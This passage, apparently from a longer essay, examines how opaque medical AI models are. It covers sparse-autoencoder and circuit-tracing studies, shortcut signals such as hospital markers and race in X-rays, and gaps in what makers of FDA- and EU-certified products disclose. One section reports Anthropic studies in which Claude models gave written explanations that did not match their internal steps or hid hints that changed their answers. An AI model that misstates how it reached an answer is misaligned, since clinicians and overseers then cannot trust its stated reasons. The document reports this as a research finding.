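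The comparison with idealised models is weaker. A physicist who treats a gas as ideal knows at what pressures the approximation fails, but a radiologist looking at a heat map has no similar way to tell when it is unreliable. Jaheen's results suggest that the maps are worst for the patients who are hardest to diagnose. Ghassemi and colleagues are therefore right about decisions for single patients, at least with today's saliency maps. A developer checking thousands of films for shortcuts can use a much rougher tool, as the chest tube example shows.

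### How a sparse autoencoder is trained and read

Even a perfect saliency map would show only where in the image the evidence was. To find out what the network detected there, researchers have to look at its internal values. These are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks store more patterns than they have units, so the patterns overlap.

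A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, built one for MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and their written reports. It works as follows:

1. MedCLIP describes each X-ray with 512 numbers. Its own weights stay fixed throughout.
2. The autoencoder multiplies the 512 numbers by a grid of weights to get 8,192 new ones, and sets any negative results to zero. These new numbers are the internal features.
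3. It multiplies the internal features by a second grid of weights to rebuild the original 512 numbers as closely as possible.
4. Training adjusts both grids to reduce a penalty:

squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the internal features

The second term adds a penalty for each active internal feature, so training leaves most of the 8,192 features at zero for any given film. Without it, the autoencoder could use all of them for every film. Renzulli and colleagues set λ to 0.0003, and about 16 internal features were active for a typical film. The autoencoder could reconstruct 98% of the variation in MedCLIP's numbers from these active features. About 30% of the internal features were "dead", meaning they never became active.

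At this stage the internal features are identified only by number. Renzulli and colleagues collected the X-rays that activated each feature most strongly and asked MedGemma, a medical model from Google that processes both images and text, what those X-rays had in common. They then gave MedGemma its own description and a set of X-rays, half of which activated the feature, and asked which ones matched the description. Guessing would be right half the time.

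The best description, of severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air, was right 82% of the time. The autoencoder had 21 different descriptions that scored at least 70%, compared with two for MedCLIP's original units, but it also had far more candidates. If the researchers tested them all, 21 out of roughly 5,700 live internal features is about the same rate as two out of 512 original units. This comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's result, because Renzulli and colleagues dropped duplicate descriptions from its list. Either way, nearly all the internal features lack a description that passes even this modest test.

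### Ten internal features from a scan

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on a much larger scale, with 909,873 CT and MRI images. It studied two image models, the medical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. For BiomedParse, the autoencoders reconstructed up to 94.1% of the variation in the model's numbers (R² = 0.941). Ten internal features recovered 87.8% of the original model's AUC on tasks such as recognising which organs an image shows.

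That percentage makes the recovery look larger than it is, because random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of BiomedParse's AUC. The table shows how much of BiomedParse's advantage over random guessing each version keeps, using AUCs calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | AUC | Share of the advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Original BiomedParse, 1,536 numbers | 0.907 | 100% |
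| Best sparse version | 0.818 | 78% |
| Ten internal features | 0.796 | 73% |
| Sparse version of an untrained network | 0.61 to 0.65 | 26% to 37% |

Ten numbers still preserved nearly three quarters of the advantage, which suggests that much of what the model uses for these tasks is simpler than expected from its size. But the tasks were about anatomy and the dataset excluded diseased patients, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis.

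Wesp and colleagues used MedGemma to describe only the 100 most coherent internal features of each model. A separate run of MedGemma then picked the right description out of five for 70 of BiomedParse's 100 features and 83 of DINOv3's, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. The descriptions covered details such as body region, scan type and the patient's age group. No radiologist checked them, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation an important next step.

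Some researchers have tried to improve a model by removing internal features. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) applied this to predicting whether prostate cancer returns within five years of surgery. Pathology models are sensitive to the scanner that digitised the tissue, even though the scanner has no bearing on the cancer. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 3,840 internal features to distinguish two scanners, then set the features that most strongly indicated one scanner to zero before training the relapse predictor.

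On tissue from the two known scanners, the average AUC rose from 0.684 to 0.696. Most of the gain came from using the autoencoder, and removing 256 scanner-related internal features added only about 0.003. On tissue that technicians had prepared or scanned in four other ways, the AUC rose from 0.614 to 0.622, but only after the researchers removed 3,500 of the 3,840 features. The AUC fell for unusually thin slices.

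Witte and colleagues found information about the scanner inside the model, but removing it helped very little. More surprisingly, the remaining 340 internal features predicted relapse about as well as the full set. Most of the model's complexity was apparently unnecessary for this task, which is a reason to look for a smaller model before calling this one irreducibly opaque.

### Tracing a language model's steps

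A named internal feature may contribute to a model's answer. To show that it does, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens to the answer. The AI company Anthropic did this for a medical question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers told its Claude 3.5 Haiku model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the right ribs, and asked which other symptom to ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

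The researchers found internal features for pre-eclampsia, although the question did not mention it. They traced how the symptoms activated these features and how the features favoured the model's answer. When they suppressed the features, the model instead suggested a symptom that fits a bile disorder. This is close to what a doctor wants from a colleague, which is a chain from findings to diagnosis to next question that someone else can check. However, the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also traces a simplified copy of the model, which leaves out part of the computation.

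Anthropic released tracing software for open models later in 2025. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) used a narrower method, testing one internal feature at a time, to investigate why models that answer questions about chest X-rays change their answers when someone rewords the question. A model might answer "no" when asked about a pneumothorax and "yes" when asked about a collapsed lung, which is the same thing. Across the models tested, between 3% and 37% of answers flipped this way.

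Researchers collected 158 cases in which rewording a question changed the answer from a small version of MedGemma, then looked for internal features that differed between the two wordings. The one that stood out had a value of 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?", so it seems to track how formal the question is. High values made the model less likely to report a finding. A question's formality is not a medical reason to withhold a finding, and no saliency map of the X-ray could have revealed its effect.

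Sadanandan and Behzadan then subtracted the change in this feature from the model's internal values. On average, this undid 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no", but it fully reversed only 23 of the 158 flips. Switching the feature off permanently reduced the share of flips from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Rewriting every question in a standard form, which requires no knowledge of the model's insides, reduced flips to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by less.

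### The missing part and the missing names

The part that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct is a poor measure of irreducible opacity, because its size indicates little about its importance. For BiomedParse, that part would be about 6% at best. The sparse versions of BiomedParse missed at most 11% of the variation, yet the best of them lost 22% of the advantage over guessing. And when Wesp and colleagues trained autoencoders on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, the autoencoders still reconstructed up to 91.5% of its variation.

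A nearly perfect reconstruction can also leave a lot unexplained. The autoencoder that Sadanandan and Behzadan used for MedGemma missed only about 0.5% of the variation, but the most important internal feature accounted for less than half of the average shift. Four other features also affected how often answers flipped. About 77 features were active for each word or part of a word, at one of the model's 34 layers. The unexplained part of a flip may therefore come from how known features work together, which a better reconstruction would not explain.

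The lack of a name for an internal feature is even weaker evidence of irreducibility. Wesp and colleagues asked for descriptions of 100 of the 8,192 features, so most are unnamed because nobody tried to name them. Others may be hard to name because the autoencoder split one medical concept across several features or merged two concepts into one. A different autoencoder might separate the concepts better.

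The evidence for irreducible opacity would be more convincing if larger autoencoders stopped improving while the part they miss still affected diagnoses, or if specialists who studied the internal features that matter most for a diagnosis could not say what those features have in common. None of these studies establishes either result, so it is still undecided whether the remaining opacity is contingent or irreducible.

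### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

A language model's written reasons are easy to obtain, but they may not describe how it reached its answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then compared its explanation with its internal steps. The model answered correctly and wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one, as children learn to do. Internally, one set of features had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit.

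A second Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The questions were not specifically medical and newer models may do better, but the test would be easy to adapt to medicine, where a suspected diagnosis mentioned in a referral letter is the same kind of hint.

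Researchers can test a model that reads X-rays by removing the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the films with plain grey images and asked the same questions about whether a finding was present. The larger MedGemma model gave the same answer as before 85% of the time, and the smaller one 66%. Some agreement is reasonable, because "no" is the right answer for both a healthy lung and a blank image. But when they used another patient's film instead, the larger model changed only about 20% of its answers.

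The larger model also answered more consistently when the researchers reworded questions, so a buyer who tested only for consistency would have preferred the model that depended less on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite *MIRAGE* (2026), in which a model that received only text ranked first on a test of questions about medical images.

These experiments tested the models' answers rather than their written reasons, but the results limit how far those reasons can be trusted. If a model would also have answered "yes" to a grey square, a shadow at the base of the left lung cannot be why it answered "yes" to the film, even if that is the written reason. A hospital can check this without access to the model's inner workings by running the same question with the image blanked out or swapped.

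### Progress since 2024 and its price

In 2024 researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to a chest X-ray model and used its internal features to help write radiology reports. By 2026 others had extended the method to whole-body scans, tissue slides and models that answer questions. The larger change is that researchers can now switch off an internal feature and measure how much the answer shifts, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did, whereas they could only argue about whether a saliency map looked right.

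The tools vary widely in how much computing they need. Switching off one internal feature in MedGemma added about 12 milliseconds to each run and needed 128 megabytes of memory. The loss of accuracy matters more, since in 1,000 questions the change would prevent about 48 flips but produce about 13 more wrong answers. Attribution maps need far more computing than predictions do, so Arends and colleagues kept their test set to 1,351 ECGs. Wienholt and colleagues' patch network produces a coarse map in a single run, but its finest map takes 4,096 runs.

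The time people spend interpreting a model is harder to reduce. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the traced steps for a prompt of a few dozen words. A manufacturer could do that for a handful of test cases, but no hospital could do it for every patient. Both teams that named internal features in medical images saved time by using MedGemma instead of doctors, so the names depend on another opaque model.

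Some of the work also has to start again when the model changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan warn that a new autoencoder may number its internal features differently, although they expect a feature with the same role to reappear. A company that updates its model would have to find that feature again and check that switching it off still helps.

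## Cases in which a model found a signal before anyone could name it

Later research may explain models that today's tools cannot. Some medical models became well known for predicting things from images in which specialists saw no sign of them, and researchers have spent years trying to find out how the models do it. One good way to test a proposed explanation is to make predictions from it alone, without the network. If these are nearly as accurate as the network's, the explanation accounts for most of what the network does.

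### A pneumonia network that recognised hospitals

A study of three American hospital systems found that networks reading chest X-rays were detecting which hospital the films came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new films from the same two places, but 0.815 on films from Indiana.

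About 34% of the Mount Sinai films were labelled as pneumonia, against 1% of the NIH films. Mount Sinai's patients were often too ill to go to the radiology department, and the labelling there also counted cases a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. As a result, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the films labelled as pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of the films not labelled as pneumonia. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film had an AUC of 0.861, which gave it about five sixths of the network's advantage over guessing. Within a single hospital, where the rule is useless, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

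These figures show that the network could have used the hospital to predict pneumonia, but not that it did. Zech and colleagues tested this by training new networks on samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varying how common pneumonia was in each half.

| Pneumonia in the training sample | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
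| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a film's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network appeared to perform on films from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it performed on films from elsewhere. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers made pneumonia more common in the NIH data instead.

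A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH films. Heat maps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspected that the network also used differences in image processing or compression, but they could not list all the cues.

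The researchers also found that a network could tell without error whether a film came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. They noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images themselves, that the emergency department's films had black and white reversed. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

Some of the physical cues remained unidentified, but a hospital could decide against buying such a network without knowing them.

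### Sex from a photograph of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks identified a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of new patients. Eye doctors do not normally try to tell sex from these photographs, and they could not do it when later tested.

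Poplin and colleagues produced attention maps, a type of saliency map, and asked three ophthalmologists to mark what each map highlighted. The ophthalmologists did not know which prediction a map was for. For blood pressure, 98% of the maps highlighted blood vessels, which makes medical sense. For the patient's sex, 78% highlighted the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), 71% highlighted vessels and 50% highlighted nothing specific. The maps came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately to produce them, so they may not show what the best networks relied on.

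*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a later network that achieved an AUC of 0.93. Its maps highlighted the fovea, the small pit responsible for sharp vision. The network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* contrasts this network with another team's, which relied on the optic disc. Both accounts could be right, since the networks are different.

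According to *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* (2023), researchers in Vancouver trained a network and used its maps to form 14 testable hypotheses about how vessels and optic discs might differ between men and women. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, then taught 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the features that emerged from this work. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their performance was 2.63 standard deviations higher.

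People can therefore learn to see at least part of the signal, so that part of the opacity was contingent. The improvement is measured against the spread of the doctors' scores, so its size does not show how much of the signal they learned. If scores typically varied by five percentage points, for example, a rise from 50% to 63% would count as an improvement of that size, and the network would still be far ahead. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) quotes a claim that the research "opens the black box of AI", which is too strong.

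Generated images may help to identify the signal. A computer can alter a photograph, rather than highlight part of it, making small, realistic changes until the network's answer switches from "female" to "male". *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* calls these altered images counterfactuals. Whatever changed may be what the network uses. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes a 2024 project by Lang and colleagues that found such changes automatically for networks trained on retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. The method suggests hypotheses but cannot show what causes a difference, and the review warns that social and cultural factors can complicate the interpretation.

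In March 2026, more than eight years after the Google result, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the prediction of sex as elusive, even with heat maps and quantitative analysis.

### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks could tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists widely believed nobody could do. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category and not a genetic one. Their main chest X-ray networks had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, and of at least 0.91 on films from other hospitals. Networks for CT scans and mammograms also did much better than chance.

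The researchers then tried to explain this by predicting race from a suspected factor alone and by retesting the image networks with that factor removed or held roughly constant.

| Suspected factor | AUC from the factor alone | AUC of the image network without its help |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Disease | 0.61 at most | 0.94 on films with no disease |
| Brightness of bone and other tissue | 0.50 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
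| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most | Not reported |

Together, the known factors give about a third of the image networks' advantage over guessing, so by this rough measure at least two thirds is unexplained. The networks may not even use these factors, because removing single factors made so little difference.

One result does not fit this account. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on films chosen so that disease was equally common in each racial group, its AUC was only 0.75. The smaller training set may explain the drop, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding films, but disease could also matter more than the other tests suggest.

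The researchers could not trace the signal to a particular part of the image. Networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of a film as with the whole film. They still identified race when filtering left only fine detail, in images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. They did better than guessing even on films shrunk to 16 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that developers probably could not remove racial information from medical images, and recommended checking each model's performance separately for each racial group.

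A signal that is present everywhere in an image may still be explainable. The brown tint of an old photograph, for example, covers the whole picture and can be described in one word. The experiments show that saliency maps are the wrong tool for this signal and that several obvious explanations are inadequate, but they don't rule out a short description.

Research on other kinds of data suggests that there may be several explanations. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but they predicted race less well, and the results did not carry over well to another institution. The networks seemed to infer race from factors already known to differ between racial groups, so little about that case remained unexplained. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*,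 found that models could learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without any image. Artificial images can also carry the signal, according to preliminary work mentioned in *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, so an image generator can evidently copy a pattern that its users cannot name.

### A candidate blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 researchers identified the signal used by a far larger model, and did so much more quickly. Pleiades, from the company Prima Mente, has 7 billion parameters and analyses the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. A classifier built on it can detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify what the classifier relied on.

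Nine internal features accounted for most of Pleiades's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation, a chemical marking on DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's, to matter most. To test the importance of fragment length without Pleiades, they chose 11 of 2,478 measurements of fragment length in different regions of the genome and put them into a logistic regression. They trained it on data from 81 people and tested it on 25 from another group.

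| Measurements in the simple model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The model with all three did no better than guessing at detecting Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that it does not simply respond to any brain disease. But with only 25 people in the main test, the true AUC for fragment length could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. On its *Life Sciences* page, the company calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained for general use). Calling the finding major is premature until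 larger studies confirm it.

The researchers made progress in explaining the model, even if the marker turns out to be worthless. They replaced an answer nobody could account for with a quantity a laboratory can measure, so someone can now prove the model wrong.

### A pattern in CT scans that still has no name

The same type of tool has also found signals that it could not explain. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests. They kept 397 internal features, each linked to at least one of 141 diagnoses made one to four years later.

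Feature I76 of the CT model was linked to later sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It responded to loops of bowel that were badly swollen and full of fluid. People who looked at the scans could see these loops, but radiologists' reports did not consistently mention them.

This approach has not worked for another feature, I87. It was linked to 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature, and between 76% and 97% of those links reappeared in three other groups of patients. I87 is more common in people who have had their gallbladder removed and, to a lesser extent, in people with certain liver conditions, but the surgery and these conditions did not fully explain its links to later disease. After a broader statistical adjustment for other features and for factors such as age and smoking, 52 of the 96 links remained.

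Holland and colleagues suggest that I87 may be a sign of disease that medicine has not yet recognised. It might instead be a mixture of several ordinary findings that the autoencoder failed to separate, a problem they report for some of their features. All the patients had needed an abdominal scan, and some of the "later" diagnoses may have been illnesses they already had. I87 therefore merits further study, but it is weak evidence of irreducible opacity.

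### Why some answers came sooner

Zech and colleagues found the hospital shortcut in the study where they built the network. Prima Mente's researchers described Pleiades in 2025, and Goodfire had linked the model's Alzheimer's predictions to fragment length by January 2026. Six years passed before anyone reported teaching doctors to see part of the signal for sex in retinal photographs. Gichoya and colleagues ended a long series of experiments in 2022 without isolating the signal for race.

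These differences seem to depend more on whether people already recorded or measured the signal than on the size of the model. Zech and colleagues knew which hospital each film came from, and biologists already measured DNA fragments in cancer research. Nobody had a similar measurement ready for whatever distinguishes a man's retina from a woman's. Model size does not explain the differences, since Pleiades has about 300 times as many parameters as the 22-million-parameter network design that Poplin and colleagues used, and 1,000 times as many as the pneumonia network.

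The retinal case also shows why a claim that nobody can explain a signal should include a date. In 2017 nobody could explain any of the retinal signal, but by 2023 researchers could explain part of it.

A handful of cases can't show how often such opacity disappears. Researchers are more likely to publish a successful explanation than months of failed attempts, and journals and readers notice only striking mysteries. The methods also favour easy cases. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues report in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* that automatic searches for abnormalities in retinal images tend to find established signs with strong contrast and clear outlines, and have trouble with less distinct ones.

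Retellings can also make a model seem better understood than it was. For example, *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* (Loch, Lopes-Rocha and colleagues, 2022) describes the pneumonia network as relying on one particular X-ray machine in an intensive care unit. Zech and colleagues reported no such machine. They found cues spread across most of the film and never identified some of them.

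To estimate how often explanation succeeds, researchers would need to choose a set of unexplained signals in advance, try to explain all of them and publish the failures. Holland and colleagues come closest, by trying to describe all 397 of their features. But counting the descriptions would not give the success rate, because some may be wrong. A feature that often appears alongside swollen bowel, for example, may be responding to something else in the same scans.

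## What makers of medical AI products leave undisclosed

The researchers who investigated the pneumonia and retina networks could run them as often as they liked and look through the training images. A hospital that buys a commercial product usually gets neither the model nor the data, so it may be unable to answer even simple questions about what the product does.

### Complexity, non-intuitiveness and secrecy

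The law professors Price and Rai (2021) divide opacity into three components in *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning*. Complexity means a model combines too many interdependent inputs for even an expert to follow. Non-intuitiveness means an expert can see the rule but cannot make sense of it. Secrecy means a developer conceals the code, the training data, the training process or the finished model. Unlike Jenna Burrell, they do not include a lack of technical knowledge, because they write about experts.

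Suppose a model predicts how well patients will respond to a drug partly from what they eat for breakfast. Perhaps richer patients eat different breakfasts and also take their pills more regularly, in which case breakfast itself has no effect. But breakfast could also affect the response directly, since grapefruit interacts with more than 85 drugs by blocking an enzyme that helps the body process them. An expert with the training data could investigate by comparing patients of similar income, or by separating grapefruit from other breakfasts. Secrecy makes non-intuitive results harder to resolve because experts can't make these comparisons if they know only that breakfast matters.

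Price and Rai point out that only secrecy results solely from somebody's choice, so it is always contingent, while complexity and non-intuitiveness may or may not be.

### What the public files on American products contain

The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for the AI devices it authorises. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 and recorded which items each contained (*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*). Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) did the same for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues (2026) checked how the makers of 1,016 devices described their algorithms (*Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine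 learning medical devices*). None of the three teams combined the items into a single score.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the product flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the product does not flag.

| Item in the public record | Share of devices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Type of algorithm, such as deep learning | 55.8% of 1,016 | Loganathan and colleagues |
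| Design of the study | 53.3% of 691 | Lin and colleagues |
| Number of patients or cases tested | 46.7% of 691 | Lin and colleagues |
| Sex of the patients | 43.5% of 168 | Almarie and colleagues |
| Both sensitivity and specificity | 29.2% of 168 | Almarie and colleagues |
| Race or ethnicity of the patients | 15.5% of 168 | Almarie and colleagues |
| Test or validation data available online | 11.4% of 691 | Lin and colleagues |

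The most common disclosure, that a product uses "deep learning", is also one of the least useful, because the term would apply equally to Mirai and to a network that reads only hospital markings.

Some of the gaps are less serious than they look, because the FDA's list includes whole PET scanners and software that only processes images, which may have no sensitivity to report. But any product that its maker tested on patients has a sample size, and hospitals need to know it. Lin and colleagues found sample sizes ranging from five people to 374,160.

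Disclosure has improved in some respects. The share of devices with data online rose from 1.6% among those cleared before 2021 to 28.4% among later ones, and the share with a test for bias between groups of patients rose from 2.5% to 19.3%. But the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

### European products

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) covers the 14 AI radiology products then available with European certification (a CE mark) in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. It scores each product on 55 questions about its development, testing, ethics and limitations, using makers' websites, scientific publications and the EU's device database. Each answer earned one point if the information was fully available and half a point if it was partly available.

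The products' scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1% (16 points out of 55). The major gaps included training data, ethical considerations, and warnings about where the product might not work.

The sample has only fourteen products, and the score weights every question equally, so a maker could gain as much by describing how patients gave consent as by publishing the product's accuracy. The ranking of products matters less than the finding that a typical maker left most questions unanswered. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites an older count of 100 CE-marked AI products, of which only 36 had peer-reviewed information about their performance.

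### Information that is missing and information that is withheld

Missing information in a public record does not prove that a company is hiding it. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked for clinical performance studies in the records of 903 devices. They found one for 55.9%. For 24.1%, the record stated that no such study had been done, and for 19.9% it was unclear whether one had.

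Nearly all medical AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This does not always require new clinical evidence. If a company never ran a study, it has no results to disclose, and the missing evidence can be obtained only by running one.

In other cases the regulator has the information. Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA publishes "releasable information" but omits most of what companies submit. Publishing those files would be enough to make the information available.

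All of these gaps are contingent. The audits count missing items, but one missing item can matter far more than ten others, so the counts cannot show what share of a product's opacity comes from these gaps.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes electronic records software for American hospitals and had 42% of the acute-care market in 2024, according to TechTarget. It also sells those hospitals a model meant to warn doctors of sepsis. The model was proprietary, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its fact sheet.

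*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The test used records from 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The AUC was 0.63, so the model's advantage over guessing was about half of what the lowest figure on the fact sheet implied. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

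The two sets of figures differ partly because Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. According to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, the Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Such warnings may be correct but are of little use, and counting them makes a model look better than it is.

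In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. A billing code shows that a hospital charged for treating sepsis at some point in a patient's stay, but it is a poor guide to when the illness began, which a doctor hoping for an early warning needs to know.

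This model was a logistic regression, so anyone with the list of features and weights could have checked a score with a calculator, without needing a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. The most important missing fact was what the model was trained to predict. One sentence disclosing it would have alerted buyers to the main problem, as it would have for the algorithm that used health care costs as a stand-in for need.

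University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later, wider study in which Epic's model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A cancer centre could not have predicted how well the model would work there from a single range on a fact sheet. In 2022 Epic revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

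In 2026 TechTarget reported on a review of Epic's prediction tools by researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. The researchers found 22 outside tests of the tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, which showed modest performance. Hospitals know much more about these tools than they did in 2020, largely because outsiders tested them.

### Why companies keep models secret

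Patents, the usual way to protect an invention while making it public, suit medical models badly. Price (2015) explains in *Black-Box Medicine* that patents take a long time to issue, while models change quickly. Patents also require a precise description, which the developer of a very complex model may be unable to give, and the US Supreme Court has made it harder to patent diagnostic methods and algorithms. Companies can instead keep their models secret, which costs little and protects them until a competitor works out the same thing. Price adds that secrecy gives companies little or no incentive to check how accurate their models are.

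The training data is usually the most valuable secret. Price and Rai note that some large technology companies give away their learning software, because a rival could easily find or write something similar. A rival would have much more trouble collecting 100,000 X-rays and paying radiologists to label them.

Competitors can sometimes copy a model without seeing inside it. In one case, researchers sent a few thousand queries to a simple online model and trained a near-copy on its answers. Experts doubt that this would work as well for complex models, so a company with a complex model may be able to publish more about it without losing its advantage. A company with a logistic regression could give away its whole product by publishing one page of weights. This risk of copying is the best argument for secrecy, and it applies to the simple models that disclosure would explain most fully.

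Protecting intellectual property does not justify most of the gaps that the audits found, though Loganathan and colleagues report that many makers cite it when they withhold details of their algorithms. A rival cannot rebuild a model from its sensitivity or from the number of women in the test group. A company could even let a hospital's experts inspect the model's weights under a confidentiality agreement, without making them public.

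Companies can also cite patients' privacy. This is a serious reason not to post medical records online, especially because people can sometimes identify a patient by combining several sources of data, but it is a weak reason to withhold totals by age and sex. As an example of how to share the records, Price and Rai point to drug trials, where companies often give access only to vetted researchers with an approved purpose.

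Another worry is that people would exploit the disclosed information, for example by slightly altering a scan so that the model returns a diagnosis that pays better. Price and Rai reply that a dishonest clinic has simpler ways to commit fraud. They worry more that policymakers will treat disclosure as a substitute for regulation. A maker could answer all 55 questions in the European audit and still sell a bad product.

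### Four ways to get more disclosed

Price and Rai doubt that ordering companies to publish everything would work, because it would be complicated and the industry would resist. They suggest using four existing institutions instead.

Governments could pay for large shared datasets, as the United States does with All of Us, a project that aims to collect health data from at least a million people. If a model were trained on such a dataset, anyone could study its training data. Some evidence for the benefits of openness comes from the economist Heidi Williams, who compared gene sequences published by the Human Genome Project with similar ones that the company Celera restricted through secrecy and contracts. She found that the public data led to more later research and products. However, shared datasets would not make products already trained on companies' private records any more transparent.

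The patent office could require applicants to deposit their training data and trained model in a public archive, much as it already requires some inventors to deposit biological materials. But companies apply for patents early, so the deposited model might differ greatly from the one that hospitals eventually use. A company could also avoid the rule by relying on secrecy instead of applying for a patent.

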